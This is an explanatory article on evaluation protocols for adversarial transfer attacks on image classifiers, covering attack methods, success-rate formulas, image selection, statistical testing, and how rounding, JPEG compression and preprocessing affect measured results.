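# How to measure adversarial transferability: evaluation protocols and benchmarks for transfer attacks on image classifiers

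## What a transfer test measures and how one is run

Adversarial transferability is the tendency of an adversarial example that fools one image classifier to fool others. An adversarial example is an image whose pixel values someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Anyone with a model's weights can make one with little computation, because the model's gradients give the direction in which to change each pixel. Transferability lets an attacker make the image on a public classifier and then use it against another whose weights are private.

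The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate model (some papers say source or substitute model) and tries to fool the victim model (or target model) with the resulting images. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images that fool the victim. It depends on the attack, the surrogate, the victim and the set of images, and it can vary widely when any of them changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017, gives a range from a few percent to almost 100%.

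An attack with full access to a model's weights and gradients is a white-box attack, and one without it is a black-box attack. Some black-box attackers send the victim many queries and learn from its outputs, but a pure transfer attacker sends none. Even so, the attacker in most published tests is well informed, because the surrogate and victim are usually trained on the same images from ImageNet, a public collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, used this setup because most earlier work had, and they note that few researchers have tried transfer between models with different training data.

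Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are much harder because many directions in pixel space lead away from the right label, but few lead to a particular wrong one. In the 2017 contest, the best untargeted entry fooled the defences 78% of the time and the best targeted entry 40%. The 40% overstates how well targeted attacks transfer, because the winning team had seen no targeted transfer in its own trials and instead aimed its images at several widely used public models, relying on the defenders having built on them.

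### From a loss function to an adversarial image

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label and $\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier $f$ gives less probability to $y$. The attacker looks for

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y).$$

The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image, and ε is the norm budget. With ε = 16/255, no colour value on the 0 to 255 scale may change by more than 16. In a transfer attack, $f$ is the surrogate, and the formula does not include the victim. The attacker therefore maximizes a quantity computed on the surrogate, while the evaluator reports one measured on the victim.

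The simplest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as linear near $x$, so that a perturbation $\delta$ adds $\delta \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ to it. If each component of $\delta$ may be at most ε in size, that sum is largest when every component takes the full ε with the sign of its own gradient:

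$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)).$$

The loss is of course not linear over a distance of 16 grey levels. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) therefore takes $T$ small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result back into the permitted box:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y))\}, \quad x_0 = x.$$

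In this field, projected gradient descent (PGD) means the same procedure started from a random point inside the box. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen label and takes steps to decrease the loss instead of increasing it.

I-FGSM is nearly unbeatable on the model whose gradients it follows, and it transfers badly. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, proposed a remedy, MI-FGSM, which keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

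$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

The division puts gradients from different steps on one scale, since their raw sizes vary a lot. The decay factor μ sets how much of the past survives: at μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM again, and at μ = 1, where Dong and colleagues found the best transfer, every earlier gradient counts in full. They made images on Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, and got these untargeted success rates at ε = 16/255, with ten steps for the two iterative methods:

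| Attack | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Increasing the number of steps from one to ten raises the success rate on the surrogate to 100% but lowers it on all three victims. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting. In their account, the iterations converge on features of the surrogate's decision surface that other models don't share, and momentum helps the image move past them. Consistent with this, they found that successive update directions vary less with momentum. They also mention that steadier steps cancel each other less, so the final perturbation is larger on average even though its maximum is the same, and that this alone may help it transfer.

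### The families of attack

Most later attacks change one part of this loop. Zhao and colleagues sort them into five families by the part changed. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme, with ensembles as a sixth family.

- Gradient stabilization changes how successive gradients combine. MI-FGSM belongs here, as do variants that compute the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image.
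- Input augmentation computes gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image. DI resizes and pads the copy, TI shifts it, SI scales its pixel values, and Admix blends in a picture from another class.
- Attacks with feature-level losses push the surrogate's internal activations away from their original values. The hope is that middle layers are less peculiar to one model than the output layer is.
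- Some attackers change the surrogate itself. They retrain it, smooth its activation functions, or send more of the gradient through its skip connections (shortcuts that let a signal bypass a layer).
- Generators are separate networks that learn from additional images to produce a perturbation in a single forward pass.
- Ensemble attacks use several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that an image which fools all of them has a better chance with a stranger. The attacker can average the models' losses, their predicted probabilities, or their logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities).

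Papers can disagree about which of these categories an attack belongs to. Variance tuning, for example, corrects each gradient using gradients from noisy points nearby. Zhao and colleagues classify it as input augmentation, while Wang and colleagues classify it as a gradient-based attack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, list it with methods that modify the loss or the backward pass. A claim that an attack is the best in its category therefore depends on which classification is used.

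### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluator first picks clean images, normally from ImageNet's validation set, and must decide how to handle those the models already misclassify, because these errors would otherwise count as successful attacks. Dong and colleagues kept only images that all seven of their models classified correctly, 1,000 in total. Li and colleagues did the same with their victim models and kept 5,000.

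Next, the evaluator runs the attack on the surrogate. This step has the most settings: the surrogate, ε, the step size, the number of iterations, and the number of augmented copies per iteration. If any of these differ between two attacks, comparing them tests more than the difference in their central ideas.

An attack computes its images in floating-point numbers, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the evaluator has to choose between testing the array in memory and testing the saved file. Kurakin and colleagues point out that rounding alone can defeat an attack designed to find the smallest possible perturbation. The evaluator should also check that the images stayed within the perturbation budget. The contest organizers enforced the budget themselves by projecting every submitted image back into the permitted box.

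The evaluator chooses the victim models and decides whether each one resizes and crops its input as it would in deployment, then feeds them the images. An untargeted attack succeeds on an image if the victim predicts any label other than the true one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim predicts the chosen label. Some papers report the victim's remaining accuracy instead of the attack's success rate, in which case a low number means a strong attack.

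Averaging over victims can shrink or reverse a difference between attacks. Wang and colleagues give results for images made on ResNet-50, with an average over thirteen models and defences for each attack. FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%, a gap of 2.6 points. But one of the thirteen is ResNet-50 itself, the surrogate, where I-FGSM scores 99.6% and FGSM 49.2%. Over the other twelve, FGSM averages 28.7% and I-FGSM 21.7%, a gap of 7 points. An average also doesn't show how an attack does against the hardest victim. The winning untargeted attack in the 2017 contest averaged 78.2% over all defences but scored 13.6% against the one that resisted it best. The runner-up averaged 77.7% and scored at least 34.1% against every defence, so a ranking by worst case would have put it ahead.

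### Where the usual setup came from

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) was the first paper to examine transfer. It tested transfer between different networks trained on the same data, and between networks trained on disjoint halves of the data or similar splits, but only on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It tentatively explained adversarial examples as inputs that are extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies close to almost every test image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a simpler cause, that networks behave in a largely linear way and a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is also aligned with another's.

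In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues measured transfer between different kinds of learning algorithm as well as within each kind, and attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Their attacker queried the victim for labels to train a substitute model, which required more access than later transfer tests allow.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended transfer tests to ImageNet. The group took 100 images that five networks all classified correctly, made adversarial versions on each network and tried them on the other four. Untargeted images transferred readily. Targeted images made on a single network almost never kept their target label on the others. Those made on an ensemble did so more often, and some of the ensemble images also fooled a commercial service, Clarifai. The gradients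 of different networks were roughly orthogonal, although their decision boundaries aligned well. This is evidence against the simple linear account, at least for large models. The perturbations were large by later standards. Their root-mean-square size in the main untargeted comparison was about 23 grey levels, more than a budget of 16 allows at any single pixel.

The 2017 contest set many of the field's habits. Its organizers collected new ImageNet-style photographs so that nobody could have tuned a method to them, released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. For each batch of 100 images, they drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks, the untargeted one with MI-FGSM at ten iterations and μ = 1. Their paper used 1,000 images, ε = 16/255 and a panel of only Inception and ResNet models. Later authors used the contest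 as a benchmark. Xie and colleagues, in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), rebuilt its top defences, followed its procedure, and reported a success rate of 73.0% for DI with momentum, against 66.4% for the winning entry.

Researchers still use the contest's settings. Wang and colleagues test on a public set of 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images, which, judging by its size and description, is the contest's development set. They use ε = 16/255 and ten iterations for untargeted attacks, and they call these parameters common practice. Their victim models include vision transformers, a newer kind of architecture, as well as convolutional networks. The choice of ten iterations may partly reflect the contest's time limit, which researchers testing attacks outside the contest don't face. Entrants had 500 seconds per batch, and the winning untargeted attack,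 which ran ten iterations on an ensemble of eight models, typically took 423 seconds.

### Three uses of a transfer rate

Papers that propose new attacks use transfer rates to rank methods. Only the order matters for a ranking, so an unrealistic budget or an easy victim does limited harm as long as every method is tested with the same one. The 73.0% and 66.4% from Xie and colleagues, for example, support a claim about two attacks on one set of defences, but they give little evidence of how often either attack would work on a system in use.

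Estimating a threat is different because the absolute success rate matters. Someone who runs a classifier wants to know how many adversarial images would fool it if the attacker used the best surrogate and method available. Averaging over mediocre surrogates underestimates that risk, while using a surrogate that shares the victim's training data may overestimate it if real attackers don't have such data.

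Transfer attacks also test defences. Some defences only hide or distort the model's gradients, which researchers call gradient masking. White-box attacks then fail because the gradients no longer give them a usable direction, but the decision boundaries barely move, so images made on an undefended surrogate still cross them. A high transfer rate is therefore strong evidence against such a defence, while a low rate is much weaker evidence for it, because another attack may succeed more often. The winning defence in the 2017 competition correctly classified 95.3% of adversarial images across all attacks, but only 11.8% of those from the most effective attack against it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished twenty-fourth.

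## Choosing the images and counting successes

An evaluator runs an untargeted attack on 1,000 images that the surrogate classifies correctly. The victim misclassifies 200 of them before the attack and 440 after it. The 440 consist of 190 of the old errors and 250 images that the victim used to get right. The other ten old errors became correct answers, because a perturbation can also push an image back across a decision boundary. The attack fools the surrogate on 950 images, and the victim misclassifies 430 of those. The transfer rate is 44.0% as a share of all 1,000 images, 45.3% as a share of the 950 that fooled the surrogate, or 31.3% if only new errors are counted, as a share of the 800 images that the victim classified correctly before the attack.

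### The formulas in use

The simplest formula counts every wrong answer. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{x_i^{adv} \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of adversarial images, $f$ is the victim, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the example this gives 440/1,000. The original image appears nowhere in the formula, so an image that the victim got wrong all along counts as a success. Their glossary describes a benign sample as one that the networks can classify correctly, and on such images the formula is sound, but nothing in it enforces the condition.

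*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. It defines transferability as 1 − Acc, where Acc is the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images. This is the same quantity that Wang and colleagues use under a different name, so it again gives 44.0%.

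Li and colleagues report the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images, which is 56.0% in the example. They chose accuracy because a reasonable success rate often requires images that every victim classifies correctly, which makes it awkward to add victims later. Anyone can compute a new model's accuracy on the existing images, but readers also need its clean accuracy (80.0% in the example) to see what the attack did. The drop of 24 points is a net figure, because the attack caused 250 new errors but also corrected ten old ones.

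*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the images that failed on the surrogate. It defines the fooling rate as Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the victim. In the example, this is 430/950. Q/P is a reasonable measure of how often perturbations that fool the surrogate also fool the victim, but an attack can score well on it by failing on its own surrogate. Suppose attack A fools the surrogate on all 1,000 images and the victim on 440. Attack B fools the surrogate on 500, the victim on 250 of those, and the victim on none of the rest. Q/P puts B ahead by 50% to 44%, although A fools the victim on 190 more images. Real attacks can fail on the surrogate this often. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FGSM failed on its own surrogate for more than half of the images,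 and Q/P would discard all of those.

Yu and colleagues' printed success rates don't seem to follow their own definition. One of their attacks, IR, fools the ResNet-50 surrogate on 92.84% of 5,000 images, so P = 4,642. Its printed rate on VGG-16 is 66.34%, which is exactly 3,317/5,000, but no whole number divided by 4,642 rounds to it. Its 77.18% on DenseNet-121 also fits a denominator of 5,000 but not 4,642. The group apparently divided by all 5,000 images. Dividing by P could raise IR's rate on VGG-16 to as much as 71.5%. The other attacks on ResNet-50 all fool the surrogate on at least 99% of images, so the choice of denominator hardly changes their rates.

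A fourth formula keeps only the images that the victim classified correctly to begin with:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i) = y_i\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i) = y_i\big)}.$$

In the example, this rate is 250/800, or 31.3%. Someone who runs the victim model will usually want this rate, because it measures the share of the model's correct predictions that the attack turns into errors.

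| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors over all adversarial images (equal to 1 − accuracy) | 440/1,000 | 44.0% |
| Fooling rate Q/P | 430/950 | 45.3% |
| Success on victim-correct images | 250/800 | 31.3% |
| Victim accuracy after the attack | 560/1,000 | 56.0% |
| Drop in victim accuracy | 80.0% − 56.0% | 24.0 points |

A reader can't convert one of these rates into another without the underlying counts. An evaluator can compute all the rates by recording whether each model classified each image correctly before and after the attack.

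For a targeted attack, the condition changes from $f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i$ to $f(x_i^{adv}) = t_i$, where $t_i$ is the label chosen for image $i$. If 15 of the 440 errors in the example matched the chosen labels, the targeted success rate would be 1.5%. Some labels are easier to reach than others, so two targeted attacks are comparable only if they use the same list of targets. The public 1,000-image set that Wang and colleagues use includes such a list. When there are only two classes, as with ballot bubbles, every wrong answer is the target, so targeted and untargeted success are the same.

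Untargeted success also counts all mistakes equally. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, found that many of their adversarial images were classified as something close to the right class, such as another breed of brown dog. They ask whether such an error should count as much as a car failing to identify a person. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, so an untargeted success rate on it probably overstates how often an attack would cause a serious mistake elsewhere.

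### Errors the victim made before the attack

Write $e$ for the victim's clean error, $r$ for the share of those old errors that are still errors after the attack, and $s$ for success on victim-correct images. The rate over all adversarial images is then

$$M = e\,r + (1-e)\,s.$$

In the example, $M$ = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.44. An attack that changes nothing has $r = 1$ and $s = 0$, so $M = e$. If the victim's clean error is 20%, that attack's success rate is also 20%.

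Something like this probably happens in Wang and colleagues' tables. One of their thirteen models is adversarially trained, meaning it was trained on adversarial examples to make it robust. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks they compare, twelve score between 39.7% and 40.8% on this model, but between 17.7% and 49.1% on Inception v3, which has no defence. The adversarially trained model probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the images with no attack at all, and weak attacks add almost nothing. Adversarially trained models do tend to be less accurate on clean images. This would also explain why I-FGSM scores higher on this model (39.7%) than on an undefended VGG-16 (36.5%), without the robust model being easier to fool. The same twelve attacks also score within a narrow range, 26.2% to 28.1%, on another defence, randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

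The targeted results fit this explanation. Eight of the nine attacks in Wang and colleagues' table of targeted input-augmentation attacks score between 0.0% and 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. A model's existing errors almost never match the target label by chance, so targeted success has no comparable floor. However, this evidence is limited because targeted attacks are harder and might score near zero on any robust model. The ninth attack, OPS, scores 45.2% and is the only one that does better on the robust model than on VGG-16 (19.7%), so its results deserve a separate check.

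The direct test is to run the 1,000 unmodified images through the model. Wang and colleagues' tables have no row for unmodified images, so 40% is only a probable floor. The lowest score for any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%, from a generator called ADA, so the clean error can't be much above 38% unless ADA corrected many errors the model already made. The tables give no lower limit. If the clean error were 15%, even I-FGSM would be fooling the model on 29% of the images it normally gets right, and the defence would look poor.

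Counting images that the victim already misclassifies also changes how far apart the attacks appear. MI-FGSM scores 40.6% on the adversarially trained model, and GRA, which averages gradients from neighbouring points, scores 49.7%, about 1.2 times as high. If the model's clean error is 38% and all the images it already misclassified stay misclassified under attack, MI-FGSM fools it on 4.2% of the images it originally classified correctly and GRA on 18.9%, more than four times as many. The order of the two attacks stays the same because one victim's existing errors raise every attack's score by about the same amount, but comparisons between victims are less reliable.

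Yu and colleagues compare how vulnerable eighteen models are to transfer attacks, using 5,000 images that their seven surrogates all classified correctly. The other eleven models may have misclassified some of these images before any attack, and those errors would count as successes. They conclude that spiking neural networks, whose units pass discrete pulses to one another, are the weakest models in the test. PGD images made on a vision transformer have a 57.3% success rate against a spiking version of ResNet-34 and 10.2% against an ordinary ResNet-50. The conclusion may be right, but we would need the spiking network's error rate on the unmodified images to tell how much of the 57.3% the attack caused.

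The ballot study has a stranger result. Its eight classifiers each label at least 99.6% of clean validation bubbles correctly, so errors made before the attack should hardly affect the success rates. Acharya and colleagues attacked each classifier in turn on 500 images, 250 blank and 250 filled, with a method that queries the model for labels. They printed and scanned the results and tested them on the other seven classifiers. Against one victim, a spiking version of VGG-16, images from each of the seven sources succeed exactly 50.0% of the time, while no other source-victim pair exceeds 40.8%. In a digital test at half the budget, the rate against this victim is again exactly 50.0% from every source, and no other pair exceeds 3.4%. Yet attacking this classifier directly with the same method, at that smaller budget and with up to 10,000 queries per image, succeeds only 14.4% of the time.

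Adversarial images made for other models should not fool a model more often than images made for that model. If the error rate is exactly half on a balanced two-class set, a fault in the test seems more likely than a real weakness, because a classifier that gave every image the same answer would have that error rate under any attack. Running clean images through the same code would settle the question, because such a classifier would get half of those wrong too.

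### Which images to keep

Most evaluators exclude images that were misclassified before the attack, so that these errors don't count as successes. They have to decide which models' mistakes disqualify an image. If they filter only on the surrogate's mistakes, images that the victim already misclassified stay in the test set and can be counted as successes.

Filtering the images separately for each victim removes those errors. Each victim then has its own denominator, so a new victim can be added without changing the rates of the others. But the victims are then tested on different images, which may account for part of any gap between their rates.

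Dong et al. and Li et al. kept only images that all their victim models classified correctly. This tests every victim on the same images and excludes errors the models made before the attack, but it may favour easy images. Ten different networks are likely to classify an image with high confidence if they all classify it correctly, and confident classifications are harder to change. Success rates may therefore be lower than if each victim were tested on all the images it classifies correctly.

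The set of images also changes with the panel of victims. Suppose a second victim joins the example and correctly classifies 700 of the 800 images that the first victim gets right. The evaluator drops the other 100, which were harder images, and the attack had fooled the first victim on 60 of them. The attack's success rate against the first victim falls from 250/800 to 190/700, or from 31.3% to 27.1%, although neither the victim nor the attack has changed. Rates from before and after the change are not comparable unless the evaluator recomputes the old ones on the new set, which requires no new attacks if the results for each image were saved.

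Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much transfer success depends on the choice of images. They selected the 19,025 ImageNet validation images, about 38% of the total, that seven networks ranging from the old AlexNet to two vision transformers all classified correctly. They attacked these images on each network and tested the results on the other six, using PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. PGD and MI-FGSM had a large perturbation budget of 38/255. The study tested the image from every iteration and counted a success if any of them worked, whereas a real transfer attacker has to commit to one image. These choices make the absolute rates higher than a standard test would give, but the differences between images are still informative.

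To find fragile images, the group divided the second-highest class probability by the highest. A ratio near 1 means that the model almost chose another class. The average transfer rates from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 were:

| Attack | Tenth of images with the lowest ratio | All 19,025 images | Tenth with the highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.8% | 16.7% | 55.8% |
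| MI-FGSM | 80.0% | 90.5% | 95.6% |

An evaluator could make PGD look nearly harmless or like a serious threat by choosing different images. The choice matters less for MI-FGSM, which succeeds on almost all of them under these settings. All of these images had passed the strictest filter, which requires seven networks to agree on the correct label, so filtering on correctness does not make images equally hard to attack.

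An attacker who is free to choose the picture can choose a fragile one, and could probably find it from the surrogate's probabilities. A success rate over random images therefore understates the threat from that attacker. Someone who must alter one particular photograph may succeed less often than the average.

Ozbulak and colleagues also tried perturbations that don't use gradients. They added uniform noise, Gaussian noise or a constant shift to the pixel values, within the same limit of 38/255 and with repeated tries. This changed the prediction of at least one network on 9,615 images, about half the set. At a budget that large, some of the images counted as transferred would have fooled the victim model with noise or a constant shift alone. Random noise at the same budget is a control that takes little compute and shows how much of an attack's success rate comes from its choice of direction.

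### Sampling error, paired tests and repeated runs

Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, computed the transfer rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. The highest and lowest rates for the same pair of models differed by up to 12.5 points, which is the figure they emphasize most. This spread is close to what we would expect from ordinary sampling error, though they take it as a sign that random selection can produce conflicting results.

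For a success rate $p$ over $n$ randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p$ near 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±3.1 points for 1,000 images and ±1.4 points for 5,000. With $p$ near 10%, it is ±1.9 points for 1,000. A 45% rate over 1,000 images has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Across 10,000 random draws of such a set, the highest and lowest rates lie nearly eight standard deviations apart, so chance alone gives a gap of about 12 points. But if two research groups each draw one set, their rates would differ by less than about 4.4 points in 95% of cases.

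The group also reports that removing the most and least fragile images reduces the gap from 12.5 to 7.6 points. The formula doesn't explain this reduction, because the error depends on the success rate and the number of images, not on how varied the images are. Removing images also changes what the rate describes, so adding images is a better way to make it more precise.

The $n$ in the formula is the denominator of the success rate. For success on victim-correct images in the example, $n$ is 800 and the interval is 31.3% ± 3.2 percentage points. The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. Acharya and colleagues cite a transfer rate of 0.6% onto a ResNet-20, or three images out of 500, as evidence that a network that had looked perfectly robust is not. The simple formula gives an interval that starts below zero, while Wilson's method, which is better suited to small counts, gives 0.2%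 to 1.7%. Printing and scanning also add random noise, so a few errors might be unrelated to the attack. The network misread none of 1,000 clean printed bubbles, which makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An interval around each rate is the wrong tool for comparing two attacks on the same images. Suppose attack A fools the victim on 440 of 1,000 images and attack B on 410. If the evaluator treats the two as separate samples, the difference is 3.0 ± 4.3 points and could easily be chance. But some images fool the victim under both attacks and some under neither, and these tell us nothing about which attack is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest. With $b$ images on which only A succeeds and $c$ on which only B succeeds, it computes

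$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If both attacks succeed on 390 images, then $b = 50$ and $c = 20$, so $z = 3.6$ and chance is a poor explanation. If both succeed on only 290, then $b = 150$ and $c = 120$, so $z = 1.8$ and the evidence is weak. The published rates are 44% and 41% in both cases. A reader who has only the rates can't run the test, which is another reason to publish results image by image.

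When a success rate averages over several victims, 1,000 images tested on 13 victims do not count as 13,000 independent trials, because a fragile image tends to fool many victims. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator can resample whole images, keeping each image's results on all victims together, and measure how much the average varies. Comparing many attacks also increases the chance of false positives. There are 351 pairs among 27 attacks, and if all 27 were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still show a "significant" difference in about 18 pairs.

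None of this covers randomness in the attack itself. PGD's starting point and DI's resizing are random, so the success rate varies somewhat with the random seed. The evaluator should repeat such attacks with several seeds and report the average and the spread. Keeping the best result for each image is a different measure that gives a much higher rate, and it overstates how often an attacker who can send only one image would succeed. If every run had an independent 40% chance of success on an image, at least one of five runs would succeed 92% of the time. Real runs on the same image are not independent, so the gain would be smaller.

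Running an attack with five seeds on the same 1,000 images averages out the attack's own randomness, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 1,000 images. Results for attacks that train or fine-tune their own surrogate also vary because each training run produces a different surrogate. Measuring this variation requires repeating the training as well as the attack, which takes far more compute.

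## Saving, resizing and preprocessing the adversarial images

When a classifier is in use, an adversarial image is rounded and saved, and then the victim's software opens the file, resizes the image, crops it to the centre, and normalizes it by shifting and scaling the values into the range that the network expects. Each of these steps can weaken the perturbation, and a researcher who passes the array straight to the network skips them all. Li and colleagues found that several earlier papers had done this, and that others had only resized the images.

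*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier as a network $g$ preceded by a normalizer $T$, so that $f(x) = g(T(x))$ for a valid image file $x$. Almost all the attacks it reviews work on $g$. An array can fool $g$ even if the nearest valid file doesn't fool $f$.

### Rounding to 8 bits

Most vision systems use image files with 8 bits per colour value, where rounding to the nearest whole number changes a value by at most half a grey level. Some formats, such as TIFF and OpenEXR, can store floating-point values, but few vision systems use them.

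Some attack settings produce images that need no rounding. Li and colleagues use steps of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. If the original is an 8-bit image, each I-FGSM step adds or subtracts exactly one grey level and the budget limits are also whole grey levels, so the finished image is already on the 8-bit grid. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255. A value that goes up $p$ times and down $10-p$ times changes by $1.6(2p-10)$ grey levels, which is 0, ±3.2, ±6.4, ±9.6, ±12.8 or ±16. All but 0 and ±16 are off the grid, although rounding moves them by at most 0.4 grey levels. PGD's random starting point and resizing the original in floating point before the attack also take an image off the grid.

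Bu and colleagues ran 20 public attack tools and measured their success rates before and after rounding the images' pixel values to whole numbers. Rounding lowered the success rates of 14 tools, eight of them by more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst cases success fell from 100% to 10%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, reports that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of about 25 grey levels but does affect much smaller perturbations, so it gives success rates only for rounded images. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that attacks which minimize the perturbation stop just across the decision boundary, so rounding can push the image back over it.

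The rounding method used to save adversarial images can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on Inception v3 and tested the saved images on the same network. The attack succeeded on 24.6% of images after rounding to the nearest whole number, 82.0% after rounding down, and 81.4% after rounding up. This is probably because many of the changes were smaller than half a grey level. Rounding to the nearest whole number erases those changes. Rounding down strengthens the negative ones, which are about half of them, by turning a change of −0.3 into −1, for example. Rounding up does the same for the positive ones.

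Transfer attacks usually spend the whole budget, and for them the choice hardly matters. Zhu and colleagues made images on Inception v3 and averaged the success rates over eight other models:

| Attack | Rounded down | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up | DMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.8% | 17.4% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| DI | 28.5% | 27.8% | 28.4% | 29.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 35.3% | 35.4% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
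| GRA | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| AdvGAN (a generator) | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 45.3% |

Rounding down and rounding up give images that differ by a full grey level wherever a value wasn't whole, but the average rates differ by at most 0.2 points. An error of half a level probably has little effect as well. The table doesn't measure the full effect of rounding because it has no column for unrounded images.

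DMS is the group's own method, which uses the surrogate's gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. They attribute its gains to preserving attack strength that ordinary rounding loses. The AdvGAN row suggests another explanation, because the three ordinary methods give almost identical results there, yet DMS adds 2.7 points. A generator never follows the gradient for the particular image, so DMS gives it a small extra attack step. An evaluator who applies DMS to one attack and ordinary rounding to another therefore treats them unequally.

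### PNG and JPEG

Wang and colleagues note that several studies test floating-point arrays, and they recommend saving the images in a standard format such as PNG or JPEG before testing. PNG is lossless, so rounding is the only change, while JPEG also discards information, especially from the fine detail where much of a perturbation may lie.

JPEG splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger for finer patterns. This can erase a small perturbation, such as a one-pixel checkerboard of ±3 grey levels added to the brightness of a flat grey patch. With the standard table of steps at quality 75, the default in the Python library Pillow, the step for the finest pattern is 50. The checkerboard's strength in that pattern is about 20, which rounds to zero, and its other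 components vanish too. A checkerboard of ±8 has a strength of about 53 in the same pattern and survives in weakened form.

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) reports the same pattern with FGSM, where compression often restored the right label when the perturbation was small but not when it was large. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) attributes the effect to the rounding of high-frequency signals, and reports that accuracy on adversarial images rises with stronger compression, then falls once the compression is too aggressive. Both papers study compression as a defence and don't establish how much a transfer rate would drop at a given quality. The drop could be larger on the victim than on the surrogate, because the attack pushes the image far past the surrogate's decision boundary, while an image that fools the victim may be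 only just past the victim's boundary.

JPEG compression changes the underlying image as well as the perturbation, so the decoded image can differ from the original by more than ε even if the array was within that limit before saving. PNG is better for comparing attacks because its compression is lossless and doesn't add to this difference. JPEG belongs in a separate test at a stated quality, with clean images compressed the same way as a control.

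### Resizing and cropping

Most convolutional networks accept images of several sizes, so code that leaves out the resize and crop still runs without an error. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this omission in TA-Bench, their benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks. In its threat model, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's preprocessing. They made I-FGSM images on ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255 and tested them with and without each victim's official preprocessing. Average victim accuracy was 87.79% with the preprocessing and 86.16% without it.

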